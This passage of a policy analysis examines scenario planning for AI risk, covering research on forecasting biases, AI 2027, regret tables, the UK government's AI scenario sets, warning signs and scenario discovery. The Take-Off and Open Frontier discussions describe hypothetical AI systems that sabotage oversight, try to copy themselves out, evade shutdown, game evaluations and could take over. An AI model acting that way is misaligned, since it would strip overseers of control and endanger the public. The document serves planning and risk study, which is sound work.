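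Adding a motive had a similar effect. Students read about a businessman under police investigation and ranked possible findings by likelihood. In one group, 23 percent ranked the finding that he had killed an employee above the finding that he was a drug addict. In another group, the killing was described as a way to prevent the employee from talking to the police, and 50 percent ranked it above drug addiction.

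The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer objected that many such errors come from how researchers word their questions. In *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky*, Collins describes his argument that the biases can disappear when people think in frequencies. Tversky and Kahneman's own data partly support him. When they asked what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one, 65 percent of respondents gave a higher figure for the second group. When they asked how many of 100 men fitted each description, 25 percent made that error. The error rate fell to 11 percent among respondents who first estimated how many of the 100 men were over 55.

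A scenario team could use this wording by asking its experts to imagine 100 possible futures and say how many have a takeoff lasting less than a year, how many have one developer in the lead, and then how many have both. This should prevent some of the most obvious contradictions, but it won't make the estimates accurate.

### Narrow ranges in energy and climate scenarios

In 2008 Granger Morgan and David Keith applied these findings to energy scenarios. They argued that detailed storylines make planners underestimate the range of possible futures, although planners use them to avoid that mistake. Morgan attributes this to people's tendency to judge an event likely if they can easily picture it. A detailed story makes one route to an outcome easy to picture and the others harder to think of. He was also troubled that a chapter in a forecasting handbook recommended using scenarios to make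 people think an event was more likely, and so get them to accept a forecast.

Several comparisons suggest that published scenarios cover too narrow a range of outcomes. Lynn Kaack, one of Morgan's doctoral students, calculated how far the US Energy Information Administration's coal forecasts might plausibly miss. Her intervals were considerably wider than the range of the agency's own scenarios. In December 2006, NASA Earth Observatory reported that a model that produced probabilities for carbon dioxide emissions over a century gave a range extending far beyond that of earlier published scenarios.

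Neither comparison shows that the stories caused the narrowness, because people are overconfident without stories too. Morgan summarises 21 studies, with over 10,000 questions in total, in which people gave ranges that should have missed the truth only 2 percent of the time but were generally too narrow. In an example from NASA Earth Observatory, the range that researchers reported for the electron's mass between 1955 and the mid-1960s did not include the value accepted today. To show that storylines increase overconfidence, a study would have to compare people who used them with similar people who did not.

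Morgan's alternative is bounding analysis. A team picks a quantity, lists every development that could make it very high and every development that could make it very low, then revises both lists several times. For AI, the quantity might be the time between the first system that matches human researchers and one that far surpasses them. Plentiful chips and AI systems that improve their own algorithms would shorten it. Slow experiments, strict regulation or a war that halted chip production would lengthen it. The method would suit a team choosing the values of a variable, but it is less suited to describing a takeover, which involves actors responding to one another.

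Morgan also found that groups such as IPCC panels often agree on narrower ranges than their members give in private. He recommends interviewing each expert before the group starts work.

### Whether scenarios change confidence

Early experiments on scenario planning produced conflicting results. In 1993 Paul Schoemaker reported an experiment in which MBA students chose their own strategic questions and estimated related quantities, such as profit margins and market shares. They gave a best estimate and a range that they were 90 percent sure contained the true value. After working with scenarios they gave wider ranges, which Schoemaker took as a sign that they had become less confident. But he had no control group, so the students might have widened their ranges only because they were answering for a second time.

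Kuhn and Sniezek did use a control group in 1996. Their psychology students forecast quantities such as the world's population and Chicago's murder rate five decades ahead. Those who read one or more scenarios were more confident in their forecasts than those who read none. Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues (2014), in *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts’ Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions*, suggest that the disagreement with Schoemaker's results might be due to the control group or to Schoemaker's students knowing more about their subjects.

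Philip Tetlock found a different problem in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). After scenario exercises, experts gave a set of mutually exclusive outcomes probabilities that added up to more than 100 percent. This can happen if each story makes its own outcome seem more likely and the expert doesn't lower the others. Suppose an expert gives three outcomes 50, 30 and 20 percent, then reads a persuasive story about each and raises the figures to 55, 45 and 35, for a total of 135 percent. Dividing each figure by 1.35 gives about 41, 33 and 26 percent, which add up to 100, but the third outcome has still gained 6 points because of a story. In Tetlock's exercises, the experts who were most willing to consider several points of view were more prone to inflating their totals this way than those who held to one big idea.

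In 2013 Meissner and Wulf reported a more favourable result. They tested students for framing bias, in which people choose differently when the same facts are worded differently. For example, a programme that saves 200 of 600 people sounds better than one that lets 400 die. Scenario work reduced the bias, and the students also rated their decisions as better. The reduction in bias is more useful than the ratings, because people who have just spent time on an exercise have a reason to think it helped.

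### Three workshops with practitioners

Phadnis and colleagues found only three experiments on whether scenario planning affects managers' judgement, by Schoemaker, Kuhn and Sniezek, and Meissner and Wulf, and all three used students. They therefore ran workshops at three American transport agencies, where company owners, transport executives and government planners judged real investments for the next 30 years. These experts knew that the agencies would consider their opinions.

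Each expert filled in a questionnaire that asked whether the agency should make each investment and how sure they were. The researchers then assigned each expert at random to one of three or four scenarios, balancing the types of organisation in each group. Each group discussed its scenario and rated the investments for that future by placing poker chips on a voting sheet. Everyone then watched videos of all the scenarios and compared the ratings. The experts repeated the questionnaire after working with one scenario and again after seeing all of them.

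Seeing several scenarios changed many opinions but did not change overall confidence. At an ocean port, 198 of 285 judgements changed, while average confidence went from 81.1 to 81.4 percent. At a state transport department, 189 of 343 judgements changed, again with no clear shift in confidence. The number of judgements there that supported the investments fell from 274 to 249.

The effect of a single scenario is more worrying. At the port, when experts changed their minds about an investment that their group had found useful in its scenario, 63 percent of the changes were in the investment's favour, compared with 47 percent for all changed judgements. When the group had found an investment wasteful, 69 percent of the changes went against it, compared with 53 percent overall. The experts had been assigned scenarios at random, and the questionnaire asked what the agency should actually do,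 so the scenario they happened to read seems to have influenced their advice about the real future. The evidence is imperfect because the experts' own votes helped to decide which investments counted as useful. Those who had been certain at the start changed only 37 percent of their judgements, compared with 71 percent overall.

For each of 13 kinds of infrastructure, 27 experts at a federal agency chose among four ways to invest, ranging from building specific projects to setting aside money for later decisions. After they saw several scenarios, the share of choices for the least flexible option fell from 65 to 50 percent, and the share for the second most flexible rose from 12 to 23 percent. This is the most encouraging result for scenario planning, because keeping options open is sensible when the future is very uncertain.

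This evidence may be weaker than it looks. The statistical test treated the answers before and after the workshop as independent, although the same 27 people gave all 351 pairs of answers. The questionnaire also indicated which options were more flexible, after an afternoon discussing which investments would be useful in only some scenarios. None of the workshops had a control group, because the agencies wanted everybody's advice, so a day of ordinary discussion might have produced the same shift.

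### "Plausible" and "surprising"

Scenario planners often ask for extreme but plausible outcomes because they believe "plausible" allows more outcomes than "probable". Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues (2025) tested this belief in *Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises*, using 264 university graduates recruited online. Participants studied diagrams of the causes of COVID-19 deaths and British house prices. They then gave a high and a low value for monthly deaths in England in February 2022 and for the median house price in August 2022. The researchers asked one group for probable values, another for plausible values and a third for surprising ones.

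The table shows the average gap between the high and low estimates for house prices. The median price at the time was £264,244.

| Word in the question | Simple diagram | Complex diagram |
|---|---|---|
| Probable | £66,000 | £85,000 |
| Plausible | £100,000 | £83,000 |
| Surprising | £174,000 | £213,000 |

"Surprising" produced much wider ranges than "plausible" or "probable". It also widened the ranges for COVID-19 deaths, but the size of that effect depended heavily on a few enormous guesses. Derbyshire and colleagues conclude that people treat "plausible" and "probable" alike, although "plausible" gave a slightly wider range for house prices, a difference that was significant only on a one-sided test. The complexity of the diagram made no reliable difference.

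This weakens the argument that scenario planners avoid the limits of probability by asking about plausibility. A team choosing values for takeoff speed could ask its experts what length of takeoff would surprise them, and make sure the values cover their answers. Wider ranges are not always better, though, because a range wide enough to avoid being wrong, such as a minute to a thousand years, can be too vague to be useful.

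Derbyshire and colleagues tested one step of scenario planning with non-specialists, on familiar quantities less than a year ahead. The other experiments are no more relevant to AI takeover. The students in Kuhn and Sniezek's study looked 50 years ahead and the transport experts looked 30 years ahead, but the researchers measured opinions and confidence, not whether the forecasts or investments turned out well. Phadnis and colleagues also mention a field study that linked scenario planning with faster growth and higher profits, but they point out that successful companies may be more likely to use it. None of these experiments shows that scenario work makes people better at preparing for an unprecedented event.

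### *AI 2027* as a single detailed path

The best-known detailed story about advanced AI is *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and colleagues published in April 2025. In it, a fictional American company, OpenBrain, automates programming and then most of its AI research during 2027. China steals one of OpenBrain's models. Researchers find signs that a later model is misaligned, the news leaks, and a small committee has to decide whether to continue. In one ending, the company continues and its AI systems eventually kill almost everyone. In the other, it slows down and builds systems that people can control, which leaves a few people with enormous power.

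Critics object that a scenario can be implausible even when each of its steps is plausible. *Conjunction Fallacy*, written long before *AI 2027*, invites readers to count the details their favourite futurist attaches to a prediction. *AI 2027* has hundreds, so it is almost certainly wrong as an exact description of the future.

This is weaker evidence about the danger of a takeover. Some steps make others more likely, since AI systems that automate research would speed up progress and leave less time for safety work. Others aren't necessary for a takeover. Even if China never stole the model, OpenBrain could still build a misaligned system and lose control of it. A takeover could also happen in ways that the story leaves out. If there were 20 mutually exclusive routes to one, each with a probability of 1 percent, the total probability would be 20 percent. Tversky and Kahneman warned that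 people who judge by scenarios tend to underrate the probability of outcomes that can come about in many unlikely ways. The same applies to a good outcome, which could also have many routes.

Defenders of detailed stories reply that detail exposes disagreements. People can argue for years about whether AI is dangerous without discovering where they differ. With a month-by-month account, a sceptic can name the first step that seems wrong. Sarma and colleagues want forecasters to establish whether experts disagree about facts, theories or values, and a story can help. Someone who doubts that AI systems will automate research disagrees about a fact that evidence may soon settle. Someone who thinks a theft by China would lead to negotiations has a different theory of politics, and someone who would accept the risk for the benefits has different values.

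The reply is good, but detail also leads readers to argue about steps that don't matter. Marking the steps on which the ending depends, and giving each a probability that assumes the earlier ones had happened, would help. The second ending of *AI 2027* does little to widen the reader's view, because both endings share the same history until late 2027. If a randomly assigned story can sway transport experts, a minister who reads only *AI 2027* may well give it too much weight.

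*AI 2027* includes dates and measurable predictions, so people can check it. In early 2026 the AI Futures Project, which produced it, graded its predictions for 2025. Progress on the quantitative measures was roughly two-thirds as fast as predicted, and most of the qualitative predictions were on track. At that pace, a milestone predicted for two years after publication would take three years, or longer if it depended on an acceleration that also came late.

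The group was grading its own work, and the predictions for 2025 mostly continued trends that were already visible. The steps that lead to a takeover come later. In the example of nine independent steps at 70 percent each, if the first three come true, the probability of the whole story rises from 4 percent to

0.7⁶ = 0.12

or 12 percent. The early successes remove three chances for the story to fail, but on the assumption of independence they provide no evidence about the other six.

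## Testing plans against scenarios and revising the set

A government can use a set of scenarios without deciding how likely each one is. It tests each of its plans against every scenario and looks for plans that would do tolerably well in all of them. Planners call this policy stress-testing. The government then chooses early signs that would show which scenario the world is moving toward, and sets a date or an event that will prompt it to revise the set.

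### A worked example

Suppose a government is considering three plans for AI. Light rules leave developers mostly free. Licensing makes them get permission before they train or release the most powerful models. Public safety investment pays for research, testing and emergency preparations but restricts nobody. The government's analysts score each plan from 0 (disastrous) to 10 (excellent) in four scenarios. The scores used here are made up for illustration.

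| Plan | Slow progress | Fast and aligned | Fast and misaligned | Misuse of open models | Average | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light rules | 9 | 8 | 0 | 3 | 5.00 | 0 |
| Licensing | 5 | 5 | 7 | 5 | 5.50 | 5 |
| Public safety investment | 7 | 7 | 4 | 5 | 5.75 | 4 |

Regret is how far a plan falls short of the best plan in the same scenario. If progress is slow, light rules score 9 and licensing scores 5, so a government that chose licensing has a regret of 4.

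| Plan | Slow progress | Fast and aligned | Fast and misaligned | Misuse of open models | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light rules | 0 | 0 | 7 | 2 | 7 |
| Licensing | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Public safety investment | 2 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 |

Safety investment has the lowest maximum regret because it is never more than 3 points behind the best plan in any scenario. Licensing has the highest worst-case score, at 5. A government that could recover from any of these outcomes might reasonably choose by regret. If a low score means something irreversible, such as a takeover, the worst case should count for more. The analysts can also set a minimum score. If every plan must score at least 4 in every scenario, light rules fail and the other two plans pass.

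When plans are ranked by their largest regret, adding a plan nobody would choose can change the winner. Suppose a proposal to halt AI development scores 1, 1, 10 and 4. Its largest regret is 8, so it loses badly. But it raises the best score in the misaligned scenario from 7 to 10, which raises the regret of safety investment there from 3 to 6. The largest regret for licensing stays at 4, so licensing now wins. Analysts should therefore include only plans that the government could actually adopt.

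### When the list of scenarios decides the answer

Leaving out a scenario can change the advice even when the scores stay the same. Suppose the analysts find the misaligned scenario far-fetched and drop it. The averages become 6.67 for light rules, 5 for licensing and 6.33 for safety investment, and the largest regrets become 2, 4 and 2, in the same order. Light rules, which had the lowest average and the largest regret, now have the best average and tie with safety investment on regret. If the analysts drop slow progress instead, licensing has the best average, at 5.67, and ties with safety investment on regret at 3.

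As in the earlier example of a $10 million safeguard, a rough probability can settle some of this. Let *p* be the probability of the misaligned scenario, and suppose that the other three are equally likely. The expected scores are

- light rules: 6.67 × (1 − *p*)
- licensing: 5 × (1 − *p*) + 7*p*
- safety investment: 6.33 × (1 − *p*) + 4*p*

Safety investment overtakes light rules when *p* passes 1/13, or about 8 percent. Licensing overtakes safety investment when *p* passes 4/13, or about 31 percent. On these scores, advisers who put the risk at 10 and 30 percent should both recommend safety investment, but one who puts it at 2 percent should prefer light rules.

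### The UK government's two sets

The UK's Government Office for Science has published two sets of AI scenarios for stress-testing plans. It built the first in 2023 for an international summit on AI safety and published it in April 2025. It issued a revised set in June 2026, so readers can compare the two.

For the Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024), officials consulted more than 70 experts. They grouped 27 uncertainties into five: capability, access, safety, use and geopolitics. Each of the five had two extreme outcomes for 2030, which gave 2⁵ = 32 combinations. The team tested every outcome against every other and eliminated the combinations that seemed particularly implausible or incoherent. Experts then voted on the remaining 13 to help choose a final five that were diverse and interesting. The team restored the detail that the two extremes had left out by giving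 each scenario scores from 1 to 5 and a full story.

The 2026 edition has six uncertainties. The UK Government separated job losses from adoption because people can use AI widely without losing their jobs to it. It also moved constraints such as chip shortages from the access uncertainty to the capability uncertainty, and renamed safety "security". In the table, an arrow shows a change from the 2023 score to the 2026 score.

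| 2026 scenario | Closest 2023 scenario | Capability | Access | Security | Adoption | Cooperation | Job losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | AI Disappoints | 1 | 1 → 3 | 4 | 2 → 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Open Frontier | AI "Wild West" | 3 → 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Augmented Growth | None | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 2 |
| Transformation Economy | AI Disrupts the Workforce | 4 → 3 | 1 | 5 → 4 | 3 → 5 | 1 | 4 |
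| Take-Off | Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge | 5 | 1 → 2 | 4 → 1 | 5 → 4 | 2 → 1 | 5 |

An annex explains most of the changes. For example, the adoption score rose in Transformation Economy because AI could not displace workers on a large scale unless many firms used it. The annex mistakenly gives Slow Burn's access score as 2, when the scenario itself has 3. It also leaves out four one-point changes, two in Transformation Economy and two in Take-Off.

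The same score can describe different futures in the 2023 and 2026 sets, because the scales also changed. In 2023, the low end of the capability scale meant systems that answered requests under human oversight, but in 2026 it means systems that automate many digital tasks and are substantially more capable than today's. A plan that passed in AI Disappoints could therefore fail in Slow Burn, even though both scenarios score 1.

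The revision also removed the 2023 scenario Unpredictable Advanced AI, in which anybody could obtain highly capable but unsafe open-source models. It scored 5 for both capability and access. According to the annex, the team merged it into Take-Off because the two overlapped. But in Take-Off the notable developers have stopped releasing open models, and the only 2026 scenario with an access score above 3 has a capability score of 1. The UK Government argues that the most capable systems would probably need so much data and computing power that a few companies would control them. That is a reasonable tendency, but the government also reports that open models currently match the best closed ones after about three months. A department responsible for preventing misuse should restore Unpredictable Advanced AI to the set.

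### Whether anyone can check the exclusions

The 2026 edition has no consistency matrix, but the UK Government describes in words how the uncertainties affect one another. For example, security tends to fall as capability rises because safety measures lag behind. Some effects could go either way, as an increase in capability could start an arms race or push countries to cooperate. The Government Office for Science reports that experts thought low cooperation fitted best with high capability and less safety. These statements don't identify the pairs that eliminated 19 of the 32 original combinations.

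The 2026 edition also gives no new count of combinations. Two extremes for each of six uncertainties would produce 64 combinations and 60 pairs, and a table of 60 judgements would fit on one page. Publishing that table would let a critic restore an excluded pair and see which futures returned to the set.

The team did at least allow some combinations that go against a general tendency. Transformation Economy scores 4 for security and 1 for cooperation, although the UK Government expects low cooperation to weaken security. In the story, this combination is possible because technical research makes AI systems behave largely as intended, while serious misuse persists because nobody can enforce the same safeguards worldwide.

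### Loss of control in Take-Off

In Take-Off, AI systems automate AI research, and from 2029 the best of them outperform experts at virtually every cognitive task. A partnership between the US government and leading companies controls access to these systems, and China is close behind. During training, the leading system acquires goals of resisting control and gaining influence, and nobody notices. Under competitive pressure, people dismiss safety concerns and give it significant control over critical systems.

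The system secretly sabotages work that could limit its autonomy. A leaked memo suggests that it tried to copy itself to an outside server, but each incident looks isolated and each fix appears to work. People still formally approve important decisions, though they almost always accept recommendations that they struggle to understand. The scenario ends in 2030, and a takeover is only a possibility in the outlook to 2040, where the system might try to keep or extend its power by using cyberattacks, disrupting infrastructure or persuading powerful people. The UK Government says this could be an existential threat in the most extreme case.

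The 2023 version, Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge, was more ambiguous because evaluators could not tell whether a system that had passed the agreed checks behaved well only because it recognised the tests. In *Future Risks of Frontier AI* (2023), a companion to the first set, the UK government named three routes to catastrophe: misalignment, dependence on one company's model, and a gradual overreliance that people cannot undo. Many experts considered an existential threat very unlikely, but the evidence was insufficient to rule it out. Take-Off combines overreliance with an AI that is definitely misaligned.

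Telling officials that the system in Take-Off is misaligned makes the scenario easier to test plans against, but it also gives them information that nobody in the story has. A plan to switch off any misaligned system would look excellent to them but achieve nothing in the scenario, because people there believe the system is safe. Officials should test a plan using only what their counterparts in the scenario could know.

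Take-Off is the only scenario with very rapid progress, so if a plan fails there, it is hard to tell whether the cause was the speed of progress, misaligned systems or racing between governments. A fast but aligned scenario, like the one in the invented table, would help to separate these causes. A department that looked for loss of control only in Take-Off would also miss it in two other scenarios. In Open Frontier, where progress has slowed, rogue systems gather resources and evade shutdown. In Transformation Economy, people overrule well-behaved systems less and less.

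### How departments use the scenarios

The scenarios contain no new UK policies, so a department can add its own and ask what would happen. The Government Office for Science provides a grid with a column for each scenario and four questions for each plan:

- What would make the plan easier or harder to deliver?
- Would it count as a success in 2030, and why?
- Who would benefit, and who would lose?
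- What would the department have to start, stop or change now for the plan to work?

Consider a rule that developers must report large training runs to the government, one of the measures mentioned in *Future Risks of Frontier AI*. The UK government warned there that transparency and oversight would achieve much less in a world with little cooperation. Putting the rule through the 2026 scenarios shows where it would run into trouble:

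| Scenario | What a British reporting rule would probably achieve |
|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Useful information, with time to act on it |
| Open Frontier | Little, because many developers are abroad and Chinese systems are the default in much of the world |
| Augmented Growth | A good deal, because allies share safety standards, though some countries may cheat |
| Transformation Economy | Little without American help, because two US companies dominate |
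| Take-Off | Very little, because Britain gets limited access to the leading systems several months late |

The grid shows that the rule depends on American cooperation in the two scenarios where US developers are most dominant. This turns a general worry about enforcement into a specific task. A sensible government would seek an agreement to share reports while it still had something to offer in return.

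The Government Office for Science also lists "low regret" actions, including international collaboration and training people to use AI safely. It did not calculate regret, and its scenario set favoured precaution because it deliberately left out any largely benign future. Cautious policies were therefore never compared with doing very little in a world where little goes wrong. The addition of Augmented Growth to the set in 2026 partly corrects this.

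Different people would also score the same future differently. When researchers showed the first set to 32 members of the public, they preferred AI Disappoints, in which investors are unhappy but jobs and society survive. A finance ministry might rank that scenario last. A department that scores its plans should record whose interests the scores represent.

The Department of Health and Social Care has adapted the 2026 set. It assumed that AI would be highly capable, chose Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off, and extended each further into the future. It then compared their effects on patients, staff, the health and care systems, and equality, and interviewed clinicians, regulators and other experts to find gaps. This is a thorough way to make general scenarios useful to one ministry, but dropping both slow scenarios leaves the department's plans untested against a slowdown.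 The published case study also does not identify any policy that the department changed as a result, so it shows how officials used the scenarios but not whether the scenarios improved their decisions.

### Choosing early signs

The UK Government tells departments to ask what they would need to monitor to know which future was approaching, but leaves them to find the answers. Each sign they monitor needs a threshold, a person who checks it and an action to take when the threshold is met. The Centre for Future Generations' study uses yes-or-no definitions, such as whether AI agents make research three times faster, which are closer to what a monitoring team needs.

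Officials can work out how much a sign should change their minds. Suppose that they think fast progress is equally likely to bring aligned or misaligned systems. They expect to hear of a system trying to copy itself in 60 percent of misaligned futures and 10 percent of aligned ones. If they hear of an attempt, the probability of misalignment rises to

(0.5 × 0.6) ÷ (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.86

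or 86 percent. If they hear of none, it falls to 31 percent. But if misaligned systems hide their attempts so well that officials would hear of one in only 10 percent of those futures, the probability stays at 50 percent either way. This is the problem in Take-Off, where a lack of confirmed incidents would be no comfort at all.

Officials should watch for conditions that an AI system would find hard to conceal. They could count the critical services in which AI acts without human approval, or record how often developers shorten their safety tests to keep up with competitors. These signs would help officials judge how much damage a misaligned system could do, though they don't prove that any system is misaligned.

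The action also has to come early enough. In the invented example, the government might begin with safety investment and switch to licensing if a sign crossed its threshold. If drafting a licensing law and hiring inspectors took two years, and AI took off in 2029, the government would have to start by 2027. Passing the law in advance, with a clause to bring it into force when needed, would shorten the delay.

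Signs can also point to several scenarios at once. The Government Office for Science listed turning points for 2025 in each of its stories, and one for AI "Wild West" was that authoritarian states would begin to sell cheap and capable AI services worldwide. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that had cost a fraction of what Western competitors spent, and China has since become the leader in open models. But capabilities also rose dramatically, which fits Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge better. A monitoring team should therefore track each uncertainty separately rather than announce which scenario has arrived.

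### Fixing a date for revision

The first UK set was about 18 months old when the government published it, and more than two and a half years old when the new edition replaced it. The new edition cites figures from METR, an organisation that tests AI models, on the length of software tasks that the best models complete about half the time. That length rose from about 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026, doubling about every three months. Elsewhere the same edition gives a doubling time of seven months, which would have taken the figure to only about 40 minutes. The measure covers structured tasks and requires only partial reliability, so it does not show that AI could do most jobs, but its rapid growth is a strong reason to revise the scenarios more often.

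The 2026 edition gives no date for the next revision. An annual review would be sensible, with an earlier one if a major event made part of the set obsolete. Examples could include a developer automating most of its own research, an open model matching the best closed one, or a confirmed case of a system evading shutdown. The team should decide in advance which events would trigger a review, because after a surprise people are tempted to explain why their old scenarios still fit.

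At each review, the team can compare the details its scenarios tied to specific dates with what happened, as the AI Futures Project did for *AI 2027*. It should then check whether current conditions still fall within the range of every variable, and rerun the tests of its main plans. If it changes a scale, it should score the old scenarios on the new one, so that readers can tell whether a different score reflects a new view of the future or just the new definition.

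### Role-play exercises

Role-play can show how people's decisions would bring about values that a morphological box only lists, such as "low cooperation". In Intelligence Rising, a game that Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox helped develop, players act as governments and technology companies. They choose what to research and which policies to pursue, and facilitators work out the consequences. A combination such as rapid progress with little safety work then results from a series of choices that each seemed reasonable to the player who made it.

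A game is a good way to test a plan that other people might resist. If one player introduces licensing, another might move its laboratories abroad or offer to cooperate in return for access to chips. A stress-testing grid would include such responses only if someone filling it in thought of them.

Unlike a morphological box, role-play needs players who understand their roles, goals for each role, rules for what actions achieve, and facilitators who can judge unexpected moves. It also covers far fewer futures, because each game follows only one path. Another group might take a different path because its members are bolder or know each other better. As with repeated runs of a computer model, the share of games that end in a takeover is not the probability of a takeover. Organisers can use the box to widen coverage by starting games from combinations that earlier groups never reached.

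### Searching for the conditions under which a plan fails

In scenario discovery, analysts start with a plan and use a computer to find the conditions under which it fails. Those conditions become the scenario. The usual order is to write the scenarios first and then test the plan in each. Benjamin Bryant and Robert Lempert described scenario discovery in *Thinking Inside the Box* (2010).

The analysts build a simulation model, choose a range for each uncertain input, and set a numerical threshold for failure, such as damage above a certain cost. They run the model hundreds or thousands of times with different inputs. A search program then looks for a region of inputs where failures are common. One program starts with all the runs and repeatedly trims a thin slice from the edge of one input's range, each time choosing the slice whose removal leaves the highest share of failures among the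 remaining runs.

Suppose that a licensing plan fails in 200 of 1,000 runs. The program finds a region where takeoff lasts less than a year and open models trail the best closed ones by less than three months. It contains 150 runs, of which 120 are failures. Two measures describe how good the region is:

- density, the share of runs in the region that fail: 120 ÷ 150 = 80 percent
- coverage, the share of all failures that the region contains: 120 ÷ 200 = 60 percent

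Trimming the region further would usually raise the density but lower the coverage. The analysts also want few conditions, because a minister can understand "fast takeoff with strong open models" but not a rule with nine parts. In this example, 80 failures lie outside the region, so the analysts should search for a second way the plan fails.

With scenario discovery, nobody has to guess in advance which combinations matter. A team that found open models uninteresting might never write a scenario about them, but the search would expose a plan's weakness to them if the simulation included it. The method needs a working simulation, numerical ranges and a measurable definition of failure, none of which a morphological box requires. Engineers can check models of energy or water supply against past data. Nobody has a comparable model of an AI takeover, so a search would mostly reveal the programmers'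 assumptions about one.

A team without a simulation can still use this approach. The invented takeover box has 18 surviving combinations when its warnings variable is removed, few enough for experts to judge a plan in each by hand. If a licensing plan failed mainly where AI systems gained power through gradual delegation, the team would have found a weakness that four stories chosen in advance might have missed.
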